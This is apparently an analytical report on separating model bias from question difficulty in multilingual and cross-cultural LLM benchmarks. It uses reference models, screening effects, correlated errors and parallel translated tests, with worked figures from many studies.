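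Qwen3-Next has similar gaps in Korean and Japanese, but Gemini's scores suggest that the gaps have different causes. Gemini does almost as well in Korean as in English, so nearly all of Qwen3-Next's Korean gap looks like bias. Gemini does much worse in Japanese, so much of Qwen3-Next's Japanese gap looks like difficulty. How much depends on the scale, since Gemini's Japanese gap is 75% of Qwen3-Next's in points but 56% in log-odds.

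These figures are F-scores, not plain accuracy. An F-score here is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions a model gets right and the share it gets right among those it attempts. This equals accuracy divided by one minus half the share of questions the model declines to answer. The two measures are close for models that nearly always answer. Gemini's overall F-score is 68.7 and its accuracy 67.9, while Qwen3-Next's are 26.3 and 24.9. The log-odds in the table are calculated as if the F-score were the chance of a right answer, which is a reasonable approximation for these two models.

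The samples are small. If the scores are treated as accuracies on independent questions, the 24.7 points left over for Korean have a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 40 points. For Japanese, the interval runs from about −9 to 24, so the leftover gap could easily be due to chance. Running each model five times reduced the effect of randomness in its answers but didn't add any questions.

The Korean result is fairly convincing even though nobody knows whether Gemini is equally good in Korean and English. For difficulty to explain the whole Korean gap, Gemini would have to be better in Korean than in English by 1.34 in log-odds, which would be surprising for a model built by an American company. Qwen3-Next is therefore probably weak in Korean, although the scores don't show whether it has trouble with the language or lacks knowledge of Korea. There is no similar argument for Japanese, where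 Gemini may score lower because the questions are harder or because it is weak in Japanese too.

### Choosing the reference

The result depends on which strong model is used as the reference. Gemini is the obvious choice because it has the highest score, but the table repeats the calculation with five references. The "left over" columns show Qwen3-Next's gap minus the reference's gap, in points.

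| Reference | Overall score | English–Korean gap | Left over for Korean | English–Japanese gap | Left over for Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 68.7 | 1.0 | 24.7 | 22.1 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | −3.6 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 18.8 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 52.8 | 5.7 | 20.0 | 26.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.9 | −2.5 | 28.2 | 18.6 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 50.8 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 25.6 | 4.0 |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4 are almost equally strong overall, so strength is no reason to prefer either as the reference. GPT-5.4 scores slightly higher in Korean than in English, while DeepSeek-V4 scores 15 points lower in Korean. As a result, all of the target's Korean gap looks like bias when GPT-5.4 is the reference, but more than half of it looks like difficulty when DeepSeek-V4 is. At least one of the two models must be more capable in one language than the other, but we can't tell which from their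 scores.

The result for Chinese depends even more on the choice of reference model. Qwen3-Next scores 9.5 points lower in Chinese than in English. Gemini scores 18.1 points lower, so with Gemini as the reference, the Chinese questions look hard and Qwen3-Next looks biased toward Chinese. Doubao-2.0-Pro-H, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scores 2.4 points higher in Chinese than in English. With Doubao as the reference, Qwen3-Next looks biased against Chinese by about 12 points. Doubao may be especially strong in Chinese, Gemini may be weak in it, or both.

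It makes sense to try several references from different developers and see which conclusions hold with all of them. The leftover gap for Korean is at least 11 points with every reference in the table, while for Japanese it falls as low as 3. But agreement among references is only modest evidence, because they may share a weakness.

Gemini has another drawback as a reference, because *MSQA* also uses it to mark the answers by checking whether each model's reply has the same meaning as the accepted answer. Human annotators checked 600 of these marks and agreed with 98% of them. Agreement was 98.0% on Gemini's own answers, 98.5% on GPT-5.4's and 97.5% on Claude-Opus-4.6's, so there is no sign that Gemini marks its own answers more leniently. With 200 answers per model, the check could miss a bias of a point or two. A bias that small wouldn't matter much here, and if it were the same in every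 language, it would raise Gemini's scores without changing its gaps between languages much. But the annotators checked only nine languages, which didn't include English, the baseline in these comparisons.

### When a model declines to answer

A reference model can also score low because it declines to answer. Claude-Opus-4.7 has an overall score of 49.0, close to GPT-5.4's, but it scores 58.4 in English and only 11.3 in Chinese and 16.9 in Thai. Using it as the reference would make the Chinese and Thai questions look extremely hard.

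The choice of reference model can reverse the conclusion. Qwen3-Next scores 17.3 points lower in Thai than in English. Gemini scores only 3.9 points lower, so with Gemini as the reference, the remaining 13.4 points look like bias against Thai. Claude-Opus-4.7 scores 41.5 points lower, so with Claude as the reference, Qwen3-Next appears to favor Thai by 24.2 points.

Abstention explains Claude-Opus-4.7's collapse in Chinese and Thai better than uneven knowledge of cultures, the explanation *MSQA* gives. The model declined to answer 38.8% of all the questions, by far the highest rate among the leading models. When it did answer, it was right 64.5% of the time, second only to Gemini. Its predecessor, Claude-Opus-4.6, declined less than half as often and scored 43.9 in Chinese and 51.0 in Thai, and the newer model is unlikely to have lost most of that knowledge.

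The F-score formula gives a rough estimate of how much abstention this would take. If Claude-Opus-4.7 were right on 64.5% of the questions it attempted in every language, it would have to decline about 90% of the Chinese questions and 85% of the Thai ones to get the scores it did. The same method gives 69% for Russian, where it scored 30.8. These rates are high but consistent with the total number of questions it declined. The three languages would account for about two-thirds of that total, and the remaining languages would have an average rate of about 18%, the same as Claude-Opus-4.6's overall rate.

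Counting only the questions a model attempts doesn't fully solve the problem. A model that often abstains may attempt only the questions that are easy for it, so its accuracy on them would make the whole set look easier than it is. Researchers could require an answer to every question, or at least publish abstention rates by language. Without either, a model that declines a large share of questions is a poor choice of reference. If the target model declines mostly in one language, it will also seem to lack knowledge that it may have. This still matters to users, who get no answer, but more training text may not fix it.

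### Questions screened against language models

Benchmark builders often remove questions that current models answer correctly, to keep the test hard. This can hide the models' bias, because the remaining questions were selected to be hard for those models.

Suppose a benchmark builder collects 200 questions about each of two countries, A and B, half of them easy and half hard. The builder tests one model on them and keeps only the questions that model gets wrong. This screening model answers 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones about A, but only 60% and 20% about B. Its accuracy is therefore 70% on A and 40% on B, and the 30-point gap is entirely bias. A second, unbiased model answers 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones for both countries. Apart from the effect of difficulty, its mistakes are unrelated to the screening model's.

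| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions kept | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Hard questions kept | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Screening model's score, all questions | 70% | 40% |
| Screening model's score, questions kept | 0% | 0% |
| Unbiased model's score, all questions | 70% | 70% |
| Unbiased model's score, questions kept | 57% | 63% |

Screening removes the biased model's gap and gives the unbiased model a gap in B's favor, because the screening model is more accurate on A and so removes more of the easy questions about A. The remaining questions about A are harder, and the check can allow for that if neither the target nor the reference was used for screening. If one of them was, its scores no longer show its bias. In practice, a screening model wouldn't score exactly zero when tested again, because its answers vary and benchmark builders usually screen with several models.

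*MSQA* screened its questions with GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, running each question five times. It flagged questions that the models answered correctly in more than three runs, and human reviewers then decided whether to revise each flagged question, replace it or move it to another tier. This is milder than discarding every question the models get right, but model scores still helped decide which questions count as easy, so models would tend to do better on the easy tier in any case.

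Later versions of all three screening models appear in the results and may share some of their weaknesses. The screening didn't use Gemini, which may account for some of its 13-point lead over GPT-5.5. It didn't use Qwen3-Next either, so comparing Gemini with Qwen3-Next avoids the most direct form of screening bias. DeepSeek-V4 is a riskier reference because the screening used an earlier DeepSeek model.

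Fabbri, Mares and colleagues used a stricter rule in *MultiNRC*. Their benchmark contains 1,055 reasoning questions written by native speakers of French, Spanish and Chinese, including riddles, grammar puzzles and calculations that depend on local customs. They kept a question only if at least three of five named models failed it. At most two of the five had answered each remaining question correctly, so their average accuracy on those questions during screening could not exceed 40%, however capable they were.

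Scores by language, calculated here from the published scores for each type of question, vary greatly between models:

| Model | Helped screen the questions | French | Spanish | Chinese | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high reasoning effort | No | 57.4% | 40.6% | 39.1% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 49.1% | 39.5% | 47.7% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 19.5% | 15.8% | 39.4% | 24.3% |
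| o4-mini, high reasoning effort | Yes | 30.2% | 20.9% | 15.4% | 22.2% |

OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost the same overall score, but o3 scores 18 points higher in French than in Chinese, while Gemini scores only 1 point higher. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. o4-mini scores 15 points higher in French than in Chinese, which looks like a result of question difficulty if o3 is the reference model, but like bias if Gemini is. DeepSeek R1 scores 20 points higher in Chinese than in French.

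Screening may have contributed to these differences, but the scores don't measure how much. o4-mini scores less than half as high as o3, a larger related model from the same company. That difference is probably due partly to size and partly to o4-mini being used to screen the questions. Gemini was also used to screen them and still matched o3, so the screening rule didn't lower every screening model's score by the same amount. A screening model can still do well if it often succeeds where the other four fail. Fabbri and colleagues' description of Spanish as the most challenging language is weak evidence about Spanish reasoning in general, because it is based on how these models did on questions chosen because models fail them.

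Researchers can test whether one model's failures identify questions that are hard for other models. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *mCSQA*, had GPT-3.5 write multiple-choice questions about common sense in eight languages and then try to answer them. They labeled the questions it got right "easy". Two human checkers per language reviewed the rest, and the researchers labeled a question "hard" if both checkers accepted it.

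The questions that were hard for GPT-3.5 were also harder for every other model tested. Sakai and colleagues trained XLM-R, a smaller model of a different type, on seven of the languages and tested it on the eighth. Its accuracy was 25 points lower on hard questions than on easy ones in English, 37 points lower in Russian and 45 points lower in Dutch. One model's mistakes are therefore informative about which questions are difficult for other models. However, some of the drop may come from faulty questions, since people also did worse on the hard set, and the researchers acknowledge that some flawed questions may have survived the checks.

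Unlike MSQA, *mCSQA* reports how many easy and hard questions each language has, so its scores can be reweighted. Hard questions make up 21% of the English test set, 36% of the Chinese and 46% of the Russian. The table shows XLM-R's scores before and after reweighting each language to match the English mix of easy and hard questions.

| Language | Easy questions | Hard questions | Actual score | Score with the English mix |
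|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.4% | 60.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Chinese | 84.1% | 48.7% | 71.3% | 76.5% |
| Russian | 68.8% | 31.7% | 51.8% | 60.9% |

Reweighting reduces the gap between English and Chinese from 9 points to less than 4, and the gap between English and Russian from 28 points to 19. These reductions, more than half of the Chinese gap and about a third of the Russian one, may overstate the effect of difficulty, because the share of hard questions in a language is largely GPT-3.5's own error rate. If GPT-3.5 is weak in Russian, it will miss ordinary Russian questions, which will then count as hard, and its weakness will be counted as difficulty.

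The selection also favored GPT-3.5. Human checkers reviewed only the questions it missed, and the researchers dropped those the checkers rejected. A faulty question could therefore stay in the test if GPT-3.5's answer matched the answer key. This may be one reason GPT-4, the stronger model, scored 47.8% in Russian without examples to learn from, compared with GPT-3.5's 53.0%. With GPT-4 as the reference, GPT-3.5 would appear to do relatively better in Russian than in English, even though it scored 24 points lower in Russian. Five crowd workers per language, voting on samples of 100 test questions, got 94% in Russian and 93% in English, which suggests the Russian questions were not much harder for people.

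## Whether strong models share the weaknesses of smaller ones

The stronger-model check gives a clear result only if the reference model is equally accurate on equally hard questions about both countries. Researchers can test this by asking a model the same question about every country, such as what share of the workforce is unemployed. Because the wording and the kind of fact stay the same, any gap in accuracy between countries is less likely to be due to harder questions.

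### Gaps on identical questions

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested 20 language models from 2023, including GPT-4, on 11 World Bank statistics, such as population and carbon dioxide emissions, for about 200 countries. It measured error as the difference between the model's number and the World Bank's, divided by the larger of the two. If the true figure is 100, answers of 50 and 200 both have an error of 0.5.

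The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. Stronger models made smaller errors, but every model had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions, and Sub-Saharan Africa was the worst region for 75% of the models. A gap of 0.1 is large compared with the most accurate model's average error of 0.19.

The gaps are larger on questions about everyday culture. *BLEND* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions that make sense anywhere, such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack, with answers collected from people in 16 countries and regions. GPT-4 was the best of the 16 models tested, but its scores on short-answer questions differed by up to 57.34 points between cultures. Some of that is due to language, because the researchers asked about most places in the local language. But GPT-4 also scored 31.63 points lower on North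 Korea than on South Korea, even though both sets of questions were in Korean.

Those models are now several generations old. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, a much newer model from Anthropic, on facts about 54 African countries. Claude answered 95.8% of the culture questions and 97.7% of the politics questions correctly, but only 26.0% of the questions about statistics such as fertility and mortality. The low score on statistics does not by itself show bias against Africa, since exact statistics are hard to recall for any country. However, the study reports that a geographic effect remains after accounting for the difficulty of numerical answers. Claude may therefore be a fair reference for the difficulty of questions about African capitals, but a poor one for questions about African health surveys.

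Claude's overall score ranged from 28.8% on Chad to 58.4% on Morocco. This is weaker evidence of uneven knowledge than it seems, because differences in the mix of questions could produce the whole range. If Claude knew every country equally well, scoring 26% on statistics questions and 97% on all others, it would score about 29% on a set with 96% statistics questions and about 58% on a set with 54%.

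*ListQA* (2026), whose questions have lists as answers, also found the lowest scores on African and Asian content in every model family and at every size. Its questions differ by continent, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

### When one template is not equally hard everywhere

Other tests that use templates found no advantage for Western countries. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models about nine countries, including the years in which wars began and leaders were born, and the locations of national parks and World Heritage sites. The models generally did best in English and other Western languages, but they sometimes answered questions about India, China and Japan more accurately than questions about Germany or Spain. A model that does well in a language may therefore not do better on questions about the countries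 where people speak it.

Even with fixed templates, the questions about Spain can vary widely in difficulty. One asks when the Navarrese Civil War began and offers four dates between 1436 and 1460. Another asks where in Spain to find the works of Antoni Gaudí, with Barcelona as an option. The researchers took the wars from Wikipedia lists, so a country with many obscure medieval wars gets harder questions than one with a few famous modern ones. This may partly explain why accuracy was relatively low on questions about Spain and Germany.

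Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025), in *Around the World in 24 Hours*, gave eight open models the date and time in one city and asked for the time in another, using 289 cities in 217 countries. They found no clear advantage for particular regions. Llama3-70B, the best model, got 56.1% of these questions right. It did best on questions involving African countries, also did well on South America and the area around Russia, and did significantly worse on North America and Oceania.

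Daylight saving time could explain much of this pattern. Russia and most African and South American countries keep the same time all year, while New Zealand, parts of Australia, and most of the United States and Canada change their clocks twice a year. A model needs to know only one time difference for Lagos, but for Chicago it needs to know two, and the dates when the clocks change. This makes the African questions easier, so a model could be biased against Africa and still do well on them.

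Holtermann and colleagues found that models were more accurate on cities whose names they predicted more easily as text, which suggests that the names had appeared often in training. Familiarity therefore seems to affect accuracy, but it doesn't always follow the division between Western and other countries. This makes it harder to choose a reference model, because neither a country's wealth nor its region reliably predicts how familiar it is to models.

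Some of the WorldBench questions are also easier to answer for rich countries. Almost everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model that answered "100%" for every country would be nearly perfect on rich countries and badly wrong on many poor ones. It would look biased against Africa even though its answers used no information about individual countries. This can't explain the overall result, since regional gaps appeared for most of the 11 statistics. Moayeri and colleagues say that emissions, renewable energy and unemployment seem to contribute most.

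The scoring rule can even reverse a gap. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) asked four models for national AI statistics, such as publication and patent counts. All four invented figures more often for the richer countries of the Global North. The study notes that many poorer countries have very small values, for which a less precise estimate still counts as accurate, and that the countries with verified figures are not a neutral sample. Its result is therefore poor evidence that models have learned more about the Global South.

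In BLEnD, difficulty depends partly on how much local people agree. Myung and colleagues marked an answer as correct if it matched any annotator's answer, so questions on which annotators disagreed had more accepted answers. Annotators also differed in how often they didn't know the answer, with an average of 1.9 such responses per question in Northern Nigeria and 0.4 in South Korea. The researchers left out questions that three or more annotators couldn't answer, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Still, a gap of 57 points is probably too large to come mainly from such differences.

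Facts of the same type can also differ in how well they are documented. *NaijaFacts* attributes the low scores on African statistics to the form in which the figures exist, rather than to a lack of figures. In WorldBench, the average error of Cohere's model fell from 0.416 to 0.231 when it could search the web, and the gap between its best and worst income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Figures for poor countries were therefore about as easy to find with a search engine as those for rich ones, so most of the original gap must have come from what the model remembered, which is bias rather than difficulty. This is only one model from 2023, but it is the most direct evidence that identical questions can reveal a real bias.

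### Whether larger models are more even-handed

Many strong models do better on some countries than on others, but the check could still work if the differences shrank as models improved. *CultureForest* (2026) tested recent models on 5,378 questions about social norms in 53 countries and regions. Each question describes a situation to which three local norms apply. In the medium format, a model judges whether each of four possible responses is appropriate and must get all four right. In the hard format, it writes its own response, and a small model trained for the purpose scores it from −100 to 100.

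The table shows average scores and their standard deviations across countries, which measure how unevenly a model performs.

| Model | Medium: average | Medium: standard deviation | Hard: average | Hard: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 53.3% | 9.3 | 51.3 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.2% | 11.4 | 56.4 | 16.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.6% | 9.9 | 57.1 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 8.5 | 26.8 | 20.8 |
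| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.4% | 8.1 | 31.3 | 20.6 |

*CultureForest* concludes that making models larger doesn't reduce the imbalance between countries, and that the gap between the best and worst country even widens in the medium format. Part of that widening comes from measuring in percentage points, because a model that averages 16% can't fall far below its average. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation across countries in the medium format is roughly 0.37 for GPT-5.2, 0.43 for Llama and 0.59 for Qwen. The stronger models are also more even across countries in the hard format. Strength therefore seems to help somewhat, but large differences remain. With about 100 questions per country, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points in the medium format, roughly half of GPT-5.2's.

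The models also tend to do well and badly on the same countries. In the medium format, the rank correlation between two models' country scores was between about 0.52 and 0.76, excluding one unusual model, Llama 4 Scout. In the hard format, it was between 0.72 and 0.98. *CultureForest* interprets this as a shared preference for certain regions. But the norms differ by country, so some countries' questions may be harder, which would make the rankings agree even if no model were biased. In the hard format, a single model scored all the responses, so its mistakes could also have made the rankings more alike.

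A model can score higher than others without having more knowledge of the cultures being tested. *CultureForest* tested each model's knowledge of norms by having it judge both the norm and its opposite. GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy in the medium format but showed knowledge of the fewest norms among the top models. Its better reasoning made up for the gap. If the target model's problem is a lack of knowledge, GPT-5.2's high score is a poor reason to choose it as the reference.

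*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, found that larger models weren't consistently better on a measure other than accuracy. The researchers asked eight models the same questions about 170 countries, in nine areas including food, religion and currency. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers for different countries, rather than marking the answers, to map which countries the model treats as similar.

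Two numbers summarize each map, one for how many distinct patterns it contains and one for how much countries have in common. Currency has many patterns, and countries have little in common because most have their own. Food has many patterns too, but neighboring countries often share ingredients and dishes. For comparison, 80 people from 16 world regions ranked the nine areas by how much they expected answers to vary between countries.

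According to MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from an AI university in Abu Dhabi, all eight models treated food like currency, as if each country's cuisine were unique to it. Llama's 8-billion-parameter version did better overall than its 70-billion-parameter version, and Gemma's 2- and 9-billion versions scored about the same. (A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

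The result shows that a mistake can persist in larger models, but it has limited bearing on the stronger-model check. The study measured how models relate countries to one another rather than how accurate they are on each country. All the models could make this mistake and still be as accurate on questions about Peru as on questions about Italy. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and the study didn't test the large commercial models that an analyst would normally use as a reference.

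### Correlated errors

Researchers can also test whether models share weaknesses by comparing their answers to individual questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They used English multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, answered by 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 on one run by the company Hugging Face. On HELM, the average pair chose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with the 33% expected if each picked a wrong option at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

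Agreement was higher between models from the same company, but it also rose with accuracy. The table shows the agreement the researchers' regression predicts between two models from different companies on HELM. "Strong" and "weak" mean one standard deviation above and below average accuracy.

| Pair of models | Predicted agreement when both are wrong |
|---|---|
| Two strong models | 74% |
| Two average models | 60% |
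| One strong and one weak | 58% |
| Two weak models | 52% |

The check usually compares a strong reference model with a weaker target, and their predicted agreement is slightly below average. The rise in agreement is therefore mainly a problem when the target is also strong, or when an analyst uses several strong references and hopes they will correct one another.

Wrong answer keys may account for part of the rise in shared errors. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model that scores 90% could have correctly answered as many as half of the questions it was marked wrong on. Other strong models would have given the same correct answers, so their "errors" would agree even if the models shared no weakness.

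Two models agree whenever both are right, so a high rate of agreement between accurate models doesn't show that they share weaknesses. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure that corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone, then divides the result by the largest value it could have. The measure is zero when the models agree as often as expected from their accuracy, and one when they always agree.

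For example, suppose two models each score 90% on four-option questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, and they would choose the same wrong option on a third of that 1%. They would therefore agree on about 81.3% of the questions. If they actually agree on 88%, the measure is (88 − 81.3) / (100 − 81.3), or about 0.36. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its final choice. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues also found more similar mistakes among more capable models.

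The check depends on the reference model's errors being correlated with the target's. If they were unrelated, the reference's errors couldn't indicate which questions are hard. But a gap in knowledge that both models share produces the same correlation as shared difficulty.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found that two models' average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65. Errors were no more alike between models from the same family than between models from different families. The paper lists three possible causes of the shared error: similar training text, features of the questions, and wrong answer keys. The results rule out wrong keys as the main cause but don't separate the other two, which correspond roughly to bias and difficulty.

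The wrong answers that models choose can suggest whether they share a weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about Colombia's legal system. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If they had lacked the knowledge and guessed, their answers would have been more spread out. They may have shared a misconception, perhaps from training on more text about other countries' laws, but a well-designed wrong option could also have misled them all. Comparing their choices with those of Colombian law students would help distinguish these explanations.

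Shared errors also appear when the questions are the same for every subject. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models the same ten yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems. All four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 questions. If their mistakes were unrelated and equally likely on every question, each model would have to be wrong almost half the time to produce that many shared errors. But some writing systems are much less well documented than others, so the shared errors here too could be a mixture of difficulty and bias.

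### How shared weaknesses affect the check

BLEnD illustrates how far the check can go wrong. Averaged over all the models, accuracy was 79.2% on the United States in English and 12.2% on Ethiopia in Amharic, a gap of 67 points. GPT-4's largest gap between any two cultures was 57.3 points. If its gap between these two was that large, an analyst using GPT-4 as the reference would attribute 57 points of the average model's gap to harder questions and only 10 to bias, even though the questions were the same.

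If the questions about Ethiopia were no harder, GPT-4 would have about 86% of the average model's weakness. Dividing the leftover 10 points by the remaining 14% would recover the full gap, but only if the analyst knew that percentage almost exactly. An estimate of 80% would give a bias of less than 50 points, and an estimate of 90% would give almost 100. Nobody knows the percentage that precisely for current models, so reporting a range is safer than correcting the leftover gap.

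The direction of the error is easier to predict for some countries than for others. When a benchmark compares the United States with a country in Sub-Saharan Africa, the reference model probably shares some of the target's weakness, at least on statistics and everyday customs, so the remaining gap is probably a lower bound on the target's bias against the African country. This reasoning doesn't apply to a comparison of Germany and Japan, because Tanwar and colleagues' results differ by model and don't consistently favor Western or Asian countries.

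Adding references helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. That made them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. By the same formula, five references with equally correlated errors would be worth about two. Some of that correlation comes from hard questions, which the references are supposed to detect, but the rest may come from shared weaknesses that averaging can't remove. Even models from different companies share many errors, so an analyst should look for references with different strengths, not just different developers.

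The Cohere result suggests that a model that can search the web may be a less biased reference than a larger model that relies on memory. If the reference answers questions about both countries equally well and the target doesn't, the target probably lacks knowledge that is readily available. Search should work best for facts such as population, which international bodies publish for every country. For customs that few people have written about online, search would favor well-documented countries, and the reference would again make the other countries' questions look harder than they are for the people who live there.

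## Tests that put the same questions in every language

A parallel benchmark uses the same questions in every language, so it controls for question difficulty without a reference model, as long as translation doesn't change how hard the questions are.

Knowledge of the subject also cancels out, because both versions ask about the same thing. The remaining difference in accuracy reflects how well the model handles each language. A model's answer to a question about boiling an egg can show that it understands Lingala poorly, but not whether it knows how people cook in Kinshasa.

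Researchers can measure how well a model handles a language without asking it questions. *Apples to Apples* recommends giving a model translations of the same sentence and recording the probability it assigns to each. The score has to cover the whole sentence, because dividing it by the number of characters or bytes, as many researchers do, makes the result depend on the writing system. Chinese, for example, needs fewer characters than English to express the same meaning, so it looks harder per character. In small models trained separately on ten languages, the score per byte had a rank correlation of −0.94 with the number of bytes, compared with 0.14 for the whole-sentence score. This method avoids the problem of question difficulty, but it doesn't show whether a model can answer questions.

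### What translation leaves out

Most translated tests were first written in English, and their content is often American or European. A common source is MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) cites earlier research which found that 28% of MMLU questions require culturally sensitive knowledge, and that 84.9% of those about geography concern North America or Europe. A model could do equally well on this test in Estonian and English while knowing little about Estonia.

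In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) examined whether translated tests can stand in for local ones. They ran 29 models on machine-translated MMLU questions and on locally written tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. Where the local test covered school subjects that also appear in MMLU, the model rankings from the translated and local tests had a Kendall correlation as high as 0.89, meaning that roughly 95% of model pairs came in the same order. For SwedishFacts, a test about Swedish people and events, the correlation was 0.51, with about 75% of pairs in the same order.

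Strong models tend to do well on any test, so some agreement between translated and local scores is expected. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the translated score helped predict the local one after allowing for a model's size and its reading comprehension in the language. For Skolprov, a set of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing questions, the translated score explained another 13% of the variation between models. For SwedishFacts, it added nothing statistically significant. About 98% of SwedishFacts questions are culturally sensitive, compared with 14% in Skolprov, which probably explains much of the difference. But SwedishFacts was also the only test without answer options, so the format may have contributed.

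Scores on locally adapted tests also correlate better with human judgments of models than scores on translated tests do. The Estonian paper cites correlations of 0.68 for locally adapted tests, such as a Chinese version of MMLU, and 0.47 to 0.49 for translated ones. In Korean, the difference was smaller, with 0.94 for local tests and 0.86 for translated ones.

Benchmark builders therefore have to trade comparable scores against local content.

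### Common sense in over 100 languages

*Global PIQA* contains both translated and local questions. For its parallel part, two English speakers wrote questions about everyday physical common sense, Google's Gemini models translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations. This part has 103 questions with four answer options each, in 131 language varieties. The non-parallel part has 100 questions for each of 136 varieties, with two options per question. Speakers of each language wrote most of these, often about local food, customs or objects.

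Even simple questions can be hard to translate. In at least 25 of the varieties, the same verb means both "melt" and "dissolve", which made a question about sugar unusable. Urhobo, a Nigerian language, has its own words only for red, white and black, so the translator borrowed words for blue and yellow. The project dropped six questions from every language because of ambiguities, but some that remain may be harder in one language than another.

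The table shows the highest score that any model achieved in four African languages. Comparing the two parts directly is misleading, because a model that guesses gets 25% right with four options and 50% with two. The last three columns are corrected for guessing in the usual way. For Lingala, the corrected scores are (92 − 25) / 75 = 89% with four options and (72 − 50) / 50 = 44% with two.

| Language | Parallel | Non-parallel | Change in points | Parallel, corrected | Non-parallel, corrected | Corrected change |
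|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 92% | 72% | −20 | 89% | 44% | −45 |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% | −19 | 93% | 52% | −41 |
| Isoko | 60% | 96% | +36 | 47% | 92% | +45 |
| Urhobo | 66% | 89% | +23 | 55% | 78% | +23 |

The correction more than doubles the drops for Lingala and Malagasy. *Global PIQA* interprets these drops as a sign that models know the cultures less well than the languages. It also warns that the non-parallel questions vary substantially in difficulty between languages. The scores for Isoko, another Nigerian language, suggest that this matters. If the change between the two parts measured cultural knowledge, the best models would know far more about Isoko daily life than about ordinary physical objects. More likely, the local Isoko questions are easy or the translated ones turned out hard. If such differences in difficulty can raise the Isoko score by 45 points,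 they could also account for much of the drop in Lingala.

Sundanese, spoken in Indonesia, is another case where a low score may have little to do with culture. No model got more than 70% of its local questions right, although the project marked only 6% of them as culturally specific. For neighboring Javanese, the top score was 93%, and 62% of the questions were marked as culturally specific. The Sundanese questions may be tricky or faulty, or models may have trouble with the language itself. A parallel Sundanese set could help distinguish these explanations, but there isn't one. Scores from native speakers would also help, but the project has them for only 12 language varieties, none of which are among the five discussed here.

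The small number of questions adds uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for Lingala's corrected drop runs from about 26 to 64 points. Each figure in the table is the best result among many models, which favors lucky scores. The two results for a language may also come from different models.

The parallel part gives clearer evidence that strong models handle some languages much worse than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored 100% in English and 32% in Ekpeye, a language spoken in Nigeria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99% in Finnish and 20% in Ekpeye. Six of the seven commercial models tested scored lowest in Ekpeye. For most other languages, the parallel questions are now too easy to reveal differences between the best models. At least one model scored 90% or more in all but six languages.

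### Local facts and translated facts

The scores of GPT-4o and other models from 2024 changed when Hupkes and Bogoychev replaced local questions with questions translated from English. The table shows the difference between the two scores for each of the three best models. The sign of the difference shows only which set of questions the model scored higher on.

| Model | Largest differences between the two sets, in points | Average difference over 30 languages |
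|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −21 and +15 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −13 and +17 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | −22 and +14 | 0.4 |

The differences nearly cancel when averaged over languages, and the models ranked in the same order on both sets. Translated questions may therefore be good enough for choosing the best model overall. They are less suitable for deciding which languages to prioritize, since the rank correlation between the two sets' orderings of languages by difficulty ranged from 0.45 to 0.88 across the 11 models.

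Hupkes and Bogoychev also translated the local questions into English, which helps separate the difficulty of a set from the difficulty of its language. The Bengali set was the 26th easiest of the 31 in its own language but the 4th easiest in English, so the models' trouble is probably with Bengali. Hindi moved from 14th to 5th, and Russian from 7th to 21st.

Most languages moved only a few places, and the rank correlation between the two orders was 0.79. Sets that were hard in the local language were usually hard in English too, so poor command of the language can't be the whole explanation. But this doesn't show whether the difficulty came from obscure questions or a lack of local knowledge.

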